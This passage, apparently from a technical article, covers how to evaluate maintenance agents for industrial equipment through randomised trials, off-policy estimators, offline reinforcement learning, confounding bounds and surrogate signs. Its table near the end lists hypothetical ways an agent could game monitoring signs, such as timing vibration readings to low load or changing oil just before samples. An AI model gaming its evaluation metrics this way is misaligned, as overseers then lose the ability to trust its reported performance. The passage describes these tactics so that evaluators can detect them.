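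- Unconfoundedness: the data include everything that influenced both the frequency and the outcome. This fails if machines at some sites got more visits and nobody recorded the site.

An evaluator can check overlap in the data but cannot test unconfoundedness. The best available check on unconfoundedness is to ask the people who made the decisions what they looked at.

The simulation can't test unconfoundedness either, because its failures depend only on recorded characteristics, the maintenance frequency and random noise. It also rules out harmful maintenance, since the term with $t$ always lowers the number of failures. The study is good evidence that the method can find the right frequency when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't show that they hold for these contracts or that the manufacturer would come within 7 percent of the lowest possible cost.

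Later work has not always had better data. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, the study of overhauls under a crew-hour budget, had to assume the effect of an overhaul because the engines in its benchmark ran to failure without maintenance.

### Live trials in data centres

Stronger tests have come from data centres, which have many similar machines, frequent failures and results within hours or days. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Deoxys*, describe Microsoft software that decides whether to reboot a server that has stopped responding or move its customers' virtual machines to another server. They trained a causal model on 20,218 such events from one month. The existing rule had chosen the response to every event, so the data had the same confounding problem as Vanderschueren and colleagues' data.

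They then tested Deoxys against the existing rule on randomly assigned servers from 25 February to 25 June 2023. The rule handled 845 events and Deoxys 802. With Deoxys, average downtime was 53 percent lower and interruptions per virtual machine were 49.5 percent lower. Each server stayed under one policy throughout. A reboot that leaves a hardware fault in place can lead to another failure soon afterwards, so if servers had changed policy between events, failures caused by one policy could have been counted against the other.

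The trial also included a small group of servers where the software always moved the virtual machines. Deoxys had 24 percent less downtime than this group and 53 percent less than the old rule. Together, these figures imply that always moving the machines would have cut downtime by about 38 percent compared with the old rule, so this simple policy would have achieved around 70 percent of Deoxys's improvement. However, the policy needs many more spare servers, and the estimate is based on only 106 events.

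Wen and colleagues ran a similar trial of HardwareDx, the Google software that prescribes repairs for technicians. When a machine fails, it goes offline for hours of tests. The software then estimates the probability that each of more than 100 replaceable parts is faulty. For any part above 50 percent, it prescribes the next step in a fixed plan. One such plan is to reseat a processor, then swap it, then swap the motherboard. The machine then repeats the tests, and the cycle continues until the machine passes or the case goes to an expert.

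The researchers compared HardwareDx with the engineers' existing system, in which many hundreds of rules add "badness" points to possible faults and the highest-scoring fault determines the repair. Google's engineers kept improving these rules and put more work into them than into HardwareDx, so this was a strong baseline. The researchers randomly assigned servers with Nvidia's H100 chips and machines with TPUs, Google's own AI chips, to one of the two systems.

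| | H100 | TPU |
|---|---|---|
| Share of machines assigned to HardwareDx | 50% | 20% |
| Repair windows in the analysis | 225 | 2,567 |
| Reduction in mean repair time (standard error) | 18.3% (7.6) | 16.1% (2.6) |
| Reduction in repair time for the slow cases that delay handover (standard error) | 28.3% (10.7) | 25.1% (2.5) |
| Cases diagnosed automatically, rules | 83.1% | 72.9% |
| Cases diagnosed automatically, HardwareDx | 93.9% | 82.8% |

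The "slow cases" row reflects Google's contracts, which require a certain share of a new cluster's machines to work before handover.

The TPU result is solid. The 95 percent interval for the reduction in mean repair time is about 11 to 21 percent. The H100 interval is about 3 to 33 percent and may be too narrow, because the researchers assigned machines rather than individual repair windows, but their standard error treats each window as independent. If every H100 machine had two windows of equal length, the standard error would be 10.7 instead of 7.6, and the result would not be statistically significant. That is an extreme case, and the similar reduction on the TPUs makes a real improvement on the H100s likely.

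Mean repair time doesn't include the cost of parts, so an agent could shorten repairs by swapping three parts at once when only one was faulty. More importantly, the measurement stops when the machine returns to service, so a repair that holds for a week counts the same as one that holds for three years.

Suppose that an average repair takes 10 hours under the rules and that 10 percent of repaired machines soon come back with the same fault. Each original fault then takes $10/(1-0.10)$, or 11.1 hours, including repeat repairs. HardwareDx would cut the single repair to about 8.2 hours, but if 26 percent of its machines came back, the total would again be 11.1 hours and there would be no saving. The real loss would be larger, because one failed machine can halt a training job that runs on thousands of others. With randomisation, Google could check this simply by following both groups of machines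 for some months and counting the returns.

### Replaying old repairs

Wen and colleagues also tested HardwareDx on 941 past repairs, chosen to be more varied and difficult than usual. The software had looked for faulty parts in the live trial, but in this replay it considered only actions that technicians often took in similar situations and chose the one most likely to make the machine pass its next test.

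An evaluator can replay a recorded repair from the first failed test, with the software choosing each action, only until the software chooses differently from the technician. Suppose the technician reseated a cable, the machine failed again, and a new graphics processor then fixed it. If the software replaces the processor first, nobody knows how the next test would have gone, because the recorded second test was run on a machine with a reseated cable and the old processor.

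The researchers therefore gave the software each recorded failed test separately and checked whether its combined suggestions included the final actions that preceded the successful test. They did in 63.4 percent of cases, compared with 56.2 percent for the existing system. When the researchers gave partial credit for suggesting some of the final actions, the figures were 73.0 and 62.5 percent.

These numbers measure agreement with past repairs. A different repair that would have worked equally well counts as a miss, and an unnecessary part swapped in the last round counts as a part the software should have suggested. The score has no penalty for extra suggestions, so a rule that recommended swapping far too many parts could score well. The replay is a reasonable check before a live trial, but it can't show how much time the software would have saved.

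### Trials for slower outcomes

A pump fleet can use the same randomised design as a data centre, but the trial has to run for years and continue through changes in staff, budgets and suppliers. At most single plants, severe failures are too rare to compare between groups (see the earlier sample sizes), so the trial would mainly measure costs, ordinary failures and wear.

Randomising by machine gives the most information per pump, as long as the groups don't affect each other. Groups that share mechanics may do so. When the agent's urgent jobs take up the crew's time, the other pumps wait longer for repairs and the agent looks better than it is. *LAVA* (2024) describes a related difficulty Google engineers had in testing software that assigns virtual machines to servers. Workloads and capacity changed too much for a before-and-after comparison, so they ran the software on half the servers.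 But one of their measures, capacity stranded in unusable combinations, was accurate only for a whole pool of servers, so they also ran the software on four entire pools.

Randomising whole sites avoids most of this interference, at a price. Pumps at one site share the same water, operators and suppliers, so they tell us less than the same number of unrelated pumps. If $m$ is the number of pumps per site and $\rho$ the correlation between two pumps at the same site, the trial needs

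$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

times as many pumps. With 200 pumps per site and a correlation of just 0.01, that is three times as many.

Even separate sites can affect each other. In *Legacy and shockwaves*, Gallaher, Graziano and Fiaschetti studied tree trimming along power lines in Connecticut, using outages from 2009 to 2015. They found that trimming reduced outages for at least four years and that the benefit spread up to 2 kilometres, so an untrimmed area next to a trimmed one would be a poor control. The four-year duration is less certain than this suggests, because the main model estimated the average effect over the four years after trimming, not the effect in the fourth year. It used a single marker for that period because the power company expected the effect to last that long.

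In a staggered rollout, every site eventually gets the agent, in random order, and sites that are still waiting serve as controls. Managers often prefer this because no site misses out. But the rollout has to last longer than the harm takes to appear. If four groups of sites start six months apart, the last group starts after 18 months. Most of the damage from the six-year replacement limit occurs after that, when no site is left under the old policy for comparison.

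The analysis can also go wrong by using sites that already have the agent as controls. Suppose one plant adopts the six-year limit two years before another. In the late plant's first year with the agent, its expected bearing failures rise from 6 to 7.8, while those at the early plant rise from 11.2 to 14.3. Because the early plant's increase is larger, comparing the two suggests that the agent prevents failures, although it is harming both plants. Detecting the harm requires controls that are still under the old policy.

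A long-lived holdout solves this by keeping some randomly chosen machines under the old policy for years after the rollout. If 40 of the 200 pumps stayed on the three-year rule, they would provide about 13 old bearings a year to compare with those from the pumps the agent manages. These 40 pumps would have a severe failure only about once in two and a half years, so the holdout is useful for tracking costs and wear but has too few failures to track spills. The main risk is that managers see savings in the first year and end the holdout just before the comparison becomes informative.

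If only one plant has the agent, randomisation is no longer possible, but a synthetic control may help. This is a weighted average of other plants, with weights $w_j$ chosen so that the average matches the agent's plant before the change:

$$\hat Y_{\text{plant}}(0)=\sum_j w_j Y_j,\qquad w_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_j=1.$$

Suppose the plant had 50, 56 and 53 ordinary repairs in the three years before the agent. In the same years, plant B had 40, 50 and 46, and plant C had 60, 62 and 60. The average of B and C equals the plant's count in each year. In the next year, B has 52 and C has 66, perhaps because of a hot summer, so their average of 59 is the estimate for the plant without the agent. The plant has 51 repairs, which suggests that the agent prevented eight. Comparing the plant only with its own previous year would suggest that the agent prevented two.

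Three matching years are weak evidence, since some mix of plants will often fit a short history by luck. The evaluator can test for this by repeating the calculation for plants that never had the agent. If gaps of eight repairs are common among them, the result means little. The method is also less useful for severe failures, because yearly counts of two or three are mostly noise.

### The objection to withholding maintenance

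Many engineers would object that it is wrong to give some machines less maintenance for an experiment. Vanderschueren and colleagues note that a randomised trial can be too expensive, impractical or even unethical, and give hospital life-support equipment as an example. They add that very infrequent maintenance may break promises about minimum service.

The objection holds for trials that would leave machines without necessary care, but most useful trials don't require that. The control machines in the HardwareDx trial got the repairs that Google's engineers had prescribed for years. A plant that gives an agent control of every pump is also experimenting on all of them, but has no control group to show whether the agent is causing harm.

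The objection also assumes that more maintenance is safer, which isn't always true. During the Second World War, the biologist C. H. Waddington and his colleagues studied two squadrons of B-24 Liberators that hunted submarines from Ballykelly in Northern Ireland. According to AOPA, an American pilots' association, only about half of their 40 or so aircraft were ready to fly at any time. Each aircraft had a scheduled service every 50 flying hours. STLE's *Sometimes less is better* reports that unscheduled repairs rose sharply after each service and then declined until the next one. Waddington concluded that this servicing was "doing positive harm by disturbing a relatively satisfactory state of affairs".

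Confounding by indication is unlikely to explain this result, because flying hours, not the aircraft's condition, determined when each service took place. Some of the later repairs may have fixed faults that inspectors had noticed, and the result comes from hurried wartime maintenance of one type of aircraft. Still, it shows that a control group that receives less maintenance is not necessarily the group at risk.

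A plant can limit the danger by randomising only between options that its engineers consider acceptable, agreeing in advance when to stop, and leaving out legally required work and equipment that protects lives. For the pumps, it could assign replacement ages of three and four years at random, with extra vibration checks on the older bearings. Engineers would learn little about a six-year limit from this, but it would provide the overlap that old records often lack. Vanderschueren and colleagues suggest such small experiments where past maintenance was too uniform to learn from.

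## Estimating a new policy from old records

A plant that can't run a long enough trial may still have years of records from before it had the agent. Off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate how a different policy would have performed. The policy that produced the records is the logging policy, and the one the plant wants to assess is the target policy. The earlier correction for machine age was a simple case, with one decision per machine. A maintenance agent decides about each pump every week, and each decision affects the pump's condition in later weeks, which makes the estimate far less certain.

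### One decision per pump

Suppose staff check 1,000 pumps once, half quiet and half noisy, and for each pump either replace the bearing or defer the job until a shutdown. They defer 90 percent of the jobs on quiet pumps and 20 percent on noisy ones. When the job is deferred, the bearing fails on 10 percent of quiet pumps and 60 percent of noisy ones. The target policy would defer every job, so its true failure rate is 35 percent.

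Of the 550 deferred bearings in the records, 105 failed, or 19 percent. This rate is too low because most of the noisy pumps got new bearings.

The direct method, also called model-based evaluation, fits a model of the outcomes and applies it to the actions the target policy would take. Let $\pi(a\mid x)$ be the probability that the target policy takes action $a$ on a pump in condition $x$, and $\hat c(x,a)$ the outcome the model predicts. Then

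$$\hat V_{\text{direct}}=\frac1n\sum_i\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat c(x_i,a).$$

A model that includes noise gives the right answer, 35 percent, and one that leaves it out gives 19 percent. The method needs a model that is accurate in every condition the pumps would reach under the target policy, and it gives no warning when the model is wrong. Models that agree where there are records can differ widely where there are none, as the three Weibull curves did earlier.

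Importance sampling, used earlier for simulations, also works on old records and needs no model of failures. It weights each record by how much more often the target policy would take the recorded action than the logging policy $\pi_0$ did:

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}}=\frac1n\sum_i \frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,c_i.$$

A deferral on a quiet pump gets a weight of 1/0.9, a deferral on a noisy pump gets 1/0.2, and a replacement gets zero. The estimate is $(45/0.9+60/0.2)/1{,}000$, or 35 percent.

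This method needs the logging probabilities, which maintenance records rarely contain, so the evaluator usually has to estimate them. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, show that estimated probabilities give a lower error than the true ones in large samples. For example, if staff happened to defer 24 percent of the noisy jobs this time instead of their usual 20, the 500 noisy pumps would count as 600 with weights based on 20 percent, but as 500 with weights based on 24 percent.

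The doubly robust estimator starts with the model's prediction and adds the weighted average of the model's errors:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\hat V_{\text{direct}}+\frac1n\sum_i \frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,\bigl(c_i-\hat c(x_i,a_i)\bigr).$$

If the model predicts 19 percent for every deferral, the correction adds 16 points and the estimate is again 35. If the model is right and the weights are wrong, the model's errors average out to zero and the estimate is still 35. The estimate is therefore correct if either the model or the logging probabilities are right. If both leave out the noise, the estimate is 19 percent.

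### A year of weekly decisions

For a sequence of decisions, trajectory importance sampling multiplies the ratios for all of them:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid x_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid x_t)}.$$

Suppose each week the logging policy defers a pump's routine service with probability 0.9 and the target policy defers it with probability 0.99. A deferral multiplies the record's weight by 1.1 and a service multiplies it by 0.1. After 52 weeks, a record with only deferrals has a weight of $1.1^{52}$, or 142.

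| Services in the year | Weight | Share of years in the logs | Share of years under the target policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 142 | 0.4% | 59% |
| 1 | 12.9 | 2.4% | 31% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 6.8% | 8% |
| 3 or more | 0.11 or less | 90% | 2% |

Years in which a pump is never serviced would make up most of the target policy's results, but a year of logs from 200 pumps has a 43 percent chance of containing none.

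The effective sample size measures how much information remains after weighting. It is approximately the number of records divided by the average squared weight. For one week, that average is $0.99^2/0.9+0.01^2/0.1$, or 1.09. For 52 weeks it is $1.09^{52}$, or 88, so 200 pump-years of logs provide about as much information as 2.3 pump-years recorded under the target policy.

So few records provide almost no information about severe failures. At a true rate of one per 100 pump-years, the logs contain about two. If servicing has no effect on severe failures, there is an 82 percent chance that both fall in years with three or more services, where they add almost nothing to the estimate. The estimated rate is then at most 0.001 per pump-year, about a tenth of the true rate. If one of them falls in a year without a service, that record alone raises the estimate to 0.71, or 71 times the true rate.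 The fleet would need about 35,000 pump-years of logs, which would take 177 years to collect, to reduce the standard error to half the true rate.

A common improvement weights each week's cost only by the decisions up to that week. The effective sample size of the 200 pump-years is then 142 for costs in week 4, 65 in week 13, 21 in week 26 and 2.3 in week 52. This gives a good estimate of the savings from skipped services, which come at once, but a poor estimate of the later damage, which is where the plant most needs the improvement.

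The doubly robust estimator has a version for sequences, which weights the model's errors by the same products. A good model can keep those errors small for ordinary costs, but not for a severe failure. Even if it correctly forecasts a 1 percent chance of failure, its error is 99 percentage points when the failure happens.

*Policy Learning With Rare Outcomes* (Hatamyar and Kreif, 2023) studies this difficulty by comparing two ways of learning a simple decision tree that chooses whom to treat, using synthetic data and a case study of health insurance and infant mortality in Indonesia. Trees trained on smoothed estimates of each person's benefit did better than trees trained directly on doubly robust scores, in which a few rare events can dominate. Smoothing might also help with ordinary pump failures, but with only two severe failures, the smoothed estimates would mostly reflect the smoothing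 model's assumptions.

### Using the pump's condition instead of its history

Two other estimators avoid the long products by relying on the Markov assumption, which is that the pump's recorded state contains everything relevant to its future.

Fitted Q evaluation estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the target policy from then on. It begins with $Q_0=0$ and then repeatedly fits a regression that predicts

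$$c+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q_k(s',a')$$

from the state and action in each record. Here $c$ is the cost in that week, $s'$ is the state a week later, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1. The first round covers one week of costs, the second covers two, and so on. The method needs a good regression and records of the states that the target policy reaches. Where records are missing, the regression makes up a value, and later rounds carry the error back to earlier states.

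Marginal importance sampling weights each state and action by how often it occurs under the two policies:

$$w(s,a)=\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_{\pi_0}(s,a)},$$

where $d$ is the share of time spent in that state with that action. If past deferrals had no effect on a pump, no weight in the weekly example would exceed 1.1. But they do have an effect, and suppose that the state is the time since the last service. In the long run, the target policy would have 59 percent of pumps at a year or more since their last service. In the logs, this is true of only about 43 of 10,400 pump-weeks. The method can use those 43 weeks wherever they occur, but it cannot make up for there being so few of them.

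In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues compared 33 methods in eight simulated settings and found that none was consistently best. Fitted Q evaluation did well when data were scarce. The researchers also warn that evaluators can't tune these methods in practice, because they have no true result to check them against.

### Fixed schedules and missing actions

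All these estimators need overlap, which means that the logging policy must have had some chance of taking any action the target policy might take in the same situation. A fixed schedule violates this condition. If staff always replace bearings at three years, the logging probability of leaving one in at that age is zero, so calculating the importance weight would require dividing by zero. The direct method and fitted Q evaluation still produce estimates, but they do so by extrapolating.

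Another ten years of records on the same schedule would only add more bearings that staff replaced at three years. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, show the same problem in a simulated moon lander whose logs rarely covered the target policy's low, sideways approaches. When they increased the logs from 1,000 flights to 5,000, the typical error of marginal importance sampling rose from 11 points to 12, while the true value was about 14.

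An evaluator with a simulator can choose what to sample, but one with only old records cannot. The same limit applied in the replay test of HardwareDx when the software chose a repair that the technician had not tried.

### Learning a maintenance policy offline

Offline reinforcement learning uses old records to search for a better policy as well as to evaluate one. The search adds a risk because it tends to select actions whose costs are underestimated, and those are often the actions with the fewest records.

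In *Offline Learning of Maintenance Policies Using Reinforcement Learning and Historical Maintenance Data*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2025) show how much the logging policy matters. They simulated a machine that is inspected every 2.5 time units and fails when its wear reaches 15. Replacing it costs 50 before a failure and 100 after one, plus downtime. The best policy replaces it when wear reaches about 10.8.

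| Source of the records | Replacement threshold learned | Cost above the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice between waiting and replacing | 10.1 | 2.0% |
| Mixture of thresholds 8, 9, 13 and 14 | 10.3 | 1.6% |
| Threshold 5 only, with invented records added | 8 | 14.0% |

The random and mixed sources each had only 100 records. The records from a threshold of 5 contained no case of waiting beyond that level, so the algorithm could not learn what waiting costs. That policy cost 56 percent more than the optimum. The researchers then created 25 artificial cases of waiting by adding increases in wear from the records to the wear of machines that staff had replaced. They also raised the estimated cost of these cases to make the algorithm cautious.

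The invented records helped because wear in the simulation grows at the same average rate at every level of wear. Real bearings often deteriorate faster near the end of their lives, so the same method could make waiting look safer than it is. The mixed records would also have been dangerous to collect, because with these settings a machine left in service just below a wear of 14 has an 85 percent chance of failing before the next inspection.

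Other studies created overlap by methods that real plants rarely use. In *An Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Maintenance Decision-Making*, Khorasgani, Wang and colleagues (2021) used records from NASA's simulated engines. These records contain no maintenance, so they inserted repairs at random and assumed that each one made the engine as good as new. Random repairs provide overlap and rule out hidden reasons for the decisions.

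Their tests also show how censored records can make neglect look better than it is. On ten engines with records that ran to failure, a policy of never repairing lost an average of 136 units per engine. On the other test engines, it earned 96, because most of those records stopped before the engine failed.

In *A maintenance planning framework using online and offline deep reinforcement learning*, Bukhsh, Molegraaf and Jansen (2022) trained an agent on simulated water pipes and then used the records from its training to learn a second policy offline. The offline method, conservative Q-learning, assigns lower values to actions that are missing from the records. The first agent did better than the usual preventive and corrective schedules, and the offline policy improved on it. But the records came from an agent that had tried many policies while learning, whereas a water company's records usually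 come from a single policy. The scoring also oddly penalised maintaining a pipe with a failure probability below 50 percent as heavily as neglecting one above 90 percent.

None of these three studies tested its policy on real equipment.

### Maersk's refrigerated containers

The most informative maintenance application is in *Statistical policy learning with industrial applications* (Nordland, 2023), which used real records to study how the shipping company Maersk approves expensive repairs to refrigerated containers. The study followed 17,704 containers, built in 2000 and 2001, for 11.5 years from the age of five and included 71,668 repair orders. An equipment manager approved or rejected each order, and after a rejection Maersk usually sold or scrapped the container.

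The managers mostly followed guidelines that set cost limits by age and region, so overlap was poor. Nordland therefore allowed the new policy to choose only actions that managers sometimes took in similar cases. *Policy Learning with the polle package* (2022), which describes the software, defines the permitted actions as

$$D^\alpha(h)=\{a:\hat\pi_0(a\mid h)>\alpha\},$$

where $h$ is the recorded history and $\alpha$ is a minimum probability. With $\alpha$ at 1 percent, the new policy could control only 22,313 of the orders. For the rest, the evaluation kept to what managers usually did.

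In one simulated test with a deliberately crude outcome model, this restriction reduced the typical error of the doubly robust estimate from about 92,000 dollars per container to 159 dollars. Without it, a few records had huge weights, which made the estimate unstable.

On the real records, the new policy gained an estimated 287 dollars per container over the 11.5 years, with a standard error of 26. For Maersk's fleet of 300,000, that would be 86 million dollars. A direct estimate without the limit was 505 dollars per container. The policy would have approved 4,786 repairs that managers had rejected and rejected 1,150 that they had approved, so it would mainly have kept old containers in service longer.

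The gain is less certain than the standard error suggests. Nordland attributes the managers' departures from the guidelines to regional demand and repair-shop capacity, and assumes that these affect a container's future profit only through the managers' decisions. But managers may have approved costly repairs where containers were scarce, and those containers would also have found more cargo afterwards. The analysis adjusted for location but not for demand at the time, so it could have attributed profits to the repairs that actually came from demand. This error would favour the new policy, which approves more repairs.

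The calculation also left out cargo spoiled by failed refrigeration units. Maersk staff suggested adding a penalty for this, which could matter for a policy that keeps older units running. Nordland recommended the policy but did not report a field trial, so nobody has checked the 287-dollar estimate against real results.

### What mechanics notice but don't record

Hidden confounding affects every estimator above. Suppose that mechanics hear which of the 1,000 pumps are noisy but don't write it down. The pumps then look similar in the records, staff deferred the job on 55 percent of them, and each estimator gives a failure rate of 19 percent for deferring every job, when the true rate is 35 percent. More records of the same kind would narrow the interval around the estimate without correcting the error.

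The evaluator can still calculate bounds. Of the 1,000 pumps, 105 failed after a deferral, and nobody knows how many of the 450 with replaced bearings would have failed without the replacement. If mechanics had deferred every replacement, the failure rate would therefore be between 10.5 percent (if none of the 450 failed) and 55.5 percent (if all of them did). These bounds assume nothing about how mechanics chose which bearings to replace, but they are too wide for most decisions.

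A narrower range requires a judgement about the mechanics. Suppose that the replaced bearings would have failed at no more than $k$ times the rate of the deferred ones. The upper bound is then

$$0.105+0.45\times0.191\,k.$$

The estimated rate is 19 percent with $k=1$, 28 percent with $k=2$, and 36 percent with $k=3$. The true $k$ is about 2.9, so an evaluator who allowed for $k$ only up to 2 would rule out the true rate. The plant can improve its guess at $k$ by asking mechanics why they replaced particular bearings and by opening a sample of the ones they removed.

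Bounds widen quickly over a sequence of decisions. If unrecorded judgement makes each weekly ratio wrong by 5 percent in the same direction, the weight for a year is wrong by a factor of nearly 13.

Wear can also distort the estimates when nobody observes it. Suppose two pumps both vibrate at 0.15 inches per second, but one has been steady for years and the other's vibration has tripled since the spring. Fitted Q evaluation and marginal importance sampling treat them as identical if the state contains only today's reading. Trajectory importance sampling remains valid as long as staff relied only on recorded information, but it has the problem of multiplying weights.

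Adding past readings to the state helps but leaves fewer comparable records. Zhou and colleagues studied the related choice of how much history to use when estimating the logging probabilities. For trajectory importance sampling, a longer history reduced variance in large samples but increased bias in small ones. For marginal importance sampling, it increased both variance and bias. Nordland judged that the Markov assumption would hold at Maersk only if the company could measure each container's condition accurately. Its data did not allow this, so Nordland used summaries of past costs and trips instead.

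### Choosing what to log

A plant can make future records more useful by having the agent record the probability of each action and by varying decisions where engineers consider either option acceptable. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, worked out which probabilities give the most accurate estimate. Their motivating example is a streaming service that recommends music or podcasts, where each decision has an immediate yes-or-no result. If the designer knows neither the target policy nor the likely results, the safest choice is to pick all actions equally often. If both are known, the best logging policy is

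$$\pi_0(a\mid x)\propto\pi(a\mid x)\sqrt{\mu(a,x)},$$

where $\mu$ is the probability of the result of interest. In a simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, 1,000 records from a well-chosen logging policy gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records from a uniform one.

For a streaming service, the result of interest is a success, so following this formula also benefits users. For a pump, it may be a failure, and following the formula then means taking the riskier action more often. Suppose the target policy splits its choices equally between two actions with failure risks of 1 and 4 percent. Under the formula, the plant would choose the riskier action two thirds of the time, raising the failure rate from 2.5 to 3 percent. A plant that uses the formula should therefore limit how often it takes riskier actions.

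A policy between the current one and the target can also provide useful logs. If the plant deferred service with probability 0.97 each week instead of 0.9, 200 pump-years of logs would be worth 98 pump-years under the target policy instead of 2.3. But each pump would average 1.6 services a year instead of 5.2, so the plant would already be taking much of the risk it wanted to assess. Engineers would have to accept that level of service first, and extra vibration checks would be sensible.

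App companies can combine old logs with live tests more easily than industrial plants can. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a notification system that uses off-policy estimates to choose which policies to test live. Each chosen policy then runs on part of the traffic, keeps some random variation and retrains every day. A bad notification policy produces evidence within days, whereas a bad policy for maintaining bearings may take years to do so.

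### A few trials where the logs are thin

Li and colleagues add a small number of trials, which they call probes, to an existing set of logs. Let $q$ be the share of the combined records in each state and action. The method chooses probes that minimise

$$\Psi(q)=\sum_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi(s,a)^2}{q(s,a)}.$$

The sum is 1 when the records match the target policy's behaviour exactly, and it becomes very large when the records contain almost no examples of something the target policy often does. The researchers prove that, for a fixed design and sufficiently accurate estimated weights, the mean squared error is at most a constant times $\Psi/n$.

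Suppose pumps would run with badly worn bearings 10 percent of the time under the target policy, compared with 0.1 percent in the logs. If we distinguish only between pumps with badly worn bearings and those without, $\Psi$ is 10.8. Adding ten pump-years with badly worn bearings to 200 pump-years of logs would reduce $\Psi$ to about 1.1.

In practice, nobody knows exactly which states the target policy would reach, so the method estimates them from the logs, then runs the probes in three equal batches and updates the estimate after each. It also accounts for which states a probe can reach. If a trial has to start with a new bearing, that bearing must first become badly worn, so collecting ten pump-years of data in that condition could take much longer than ten pump-years.

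In a small grid world with a true value of 3.0, 100 logged runs alone gave a mean squared error of 8.8. Five probes reduced it to 0.09, while five runs of the target policy reduced it to 0.74. With 100 or more probes, the two approaches were about equally accurate. Another test used real traffic records from the self-driving car company Waymo. With 1,000 logged scenes and 50 probes, the typical error was 70 percent lower than with the logs alone and about half the error with 50 runs of the target policy. With 500 logged scenes and 100 probes, running the target policy was slightly more accurate.

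The probes took place in a driving simulator, where a crash is harmless. The method does not limit the damage a probe may cause, and it deliberately directs probes to situations that the logging policy avoided, perhaps for good reason. For the pumps, these would include bearings well past the age limit. Based on the earlier figures, keeping ten bearings in service for a year past the age of 3.4 years would cause an average of 0.25 severe failures. That might be acceptable with frequent vibration checks and an independent shut-off switch, but not where a leak could kill someone. The method also estimates only average performance, and the researchers leave the worst outcomes to future work.

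### Estimating only a small change

The safest of these remedies is to ask a smaller question. Qiu, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?*, describe how Uber estimates the long-term effect of slightly more or fewer late food deliveries. Their method compares what customers do after late and punctual deliveries of similar orders. For the pumps, let $D_t$ be 1 if staff defer a service in week $t$ and 0 if they do it, and let $p_t$ be the probability of deferral given the records. The effect of a small increase in deferrals is approximately the average of

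$$\left(\frac{D_t}{p_t}-\frac{1-D_t}{1-p_t}\right)\sum_{s=t}^{t+K}c_s,$$

where the sum is the pump's cost over the next $K$ weeks. Each term weights a single decision, so with $p_t=0.9$ no weight is larger than 10, however long the records are.

The method allows for hidden states, such as a customer's patience or a bearing's wear, but it rests on four assumptions. The past must affect the future only through the current hidden state and the recorded information. Decisions must be as good as random given what the records show, so a mechanic who acts on unrecorded pump noise would still bias the result. Both actions must remain possible in every recorded situation. Finally, the effect of a decision must fade exponentially. If it fades by a factor of $e$ every six months, tracking costs for one year could miss up to 14 percent of the largest effect the assumption allows, and tracking them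 for two years could miss up to 2 percent.

Qiu and colleagues keep Uber's own results confidential. They checked the method in a simulated delivery market, built so that late deliveries were random given the recorded information. A plant can use the method without a new trial if its past decisions varied enough. Otherwise, it could vary the timing of services by a few weeks, which should be safe for most pumps if engineers set the limits.

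The result doesn't apply to large changes. At a replacement age of three years, a slight increase lowers the pump fleet's cost at a rate of about 0.022 units per pump for each added year. Extrapolating that rate to six years predicts an 11 percent saving, but the true result is a 14 percent loss. A plant could move in small steps and re-estimate after each, but every step must last long enough to show its effect on wear.

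## Using early signs in place of late failures

Because wear and severe failures take so long to show, most plants will judge an agent by something they can measure sooner, such as vibration. Such a measurement is called a surrogate because it stands in for the late outcome that matters.

A surrogate has to reflect every effect that the agent's decisions have on failures. A measurement can predict failures without doing this. Noisy bearings seize more often than quiet ones, but a soundproof hood reduces the noise without changing the bearing. Measuring a cause of failure isn't enough either. Dirty oil ruins bearings, but an evaluation based only on the oil would miss any harm from leaving bearings in too long.

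### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, made this requirement precise for medical trials. For the pumps, let $s_t$ be a pump's vibration history up to time $t$, and $a$ the policy in charge. The criterion is

$$h(t\mid s_t,a)=h(t\mid s_t).$$

Two pumps with the same vibration history must have the same hazard rate, even if the agent maintains one and the old rule maintains the other. Prentice adds that the sign must predict failure, because otherwise a difference in the sign would not indicate a difference in failures.

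A measurement can meet the criterion for one comparison and fail it for another. In Prentice's example, blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs. Similarly, vibration might work as a surrogate when comparing two bearing greases but not two replacement ages for shaft seals.

The limit a plant sets between a good and a bad reading also matters. Prentice considers breast cancer screening trials that count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out rarely kill, but narrow enough that women with advanced cancer face the same risk whether or not they were screened. A plant that counts pumps with "high vibration" has the same difficulty. If the limit is high, some bearings will fail before they reach it. A low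 limit groups slightly worn bearings with badly worn ones, and an agent that leaves bearings in longer will have more of the badly worn ones.

The table lists some ways an agent could make four common signs stop predicting failures. These examples are hypothetical because published tests of the signs as surrogates for judging maintenance agents are hard to find.

| Sign | Failures change but the sign does not | The sign changes but failures do not |
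|---|---|---|
| Vibration | The agent postpones new shaft seals, which can crack without making the pump vibrate | The agent schedules readings for times when the pump runs at low load |
| Metal particles in the oil | The agent runs the pump at a load that cracks the shaft, which sheds little metal | The agent orders an oil change just before each sample |
| Overdue work | The agent raises the replacement age from three years to five, so no job is late | The agent cancels jobs that were useless anyway |
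| Number of alarms | The agent takes longer to respond to each alarm | The agent merges several alarms about one fault into one |

### The surrogate index

Several signs together can capture more of an agent's effect than any one of them. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine them into a single prediction of the late outcome. Let $Y$ be that outcome, such as a severe failure in the year after the readings, $s$ the early signs, and $x$ whatever the plant knew about the pump beforehand. The index comes from older records that contain both the signs and the outcome:

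$$m(s,x)=E[Y\mid s,x].$$

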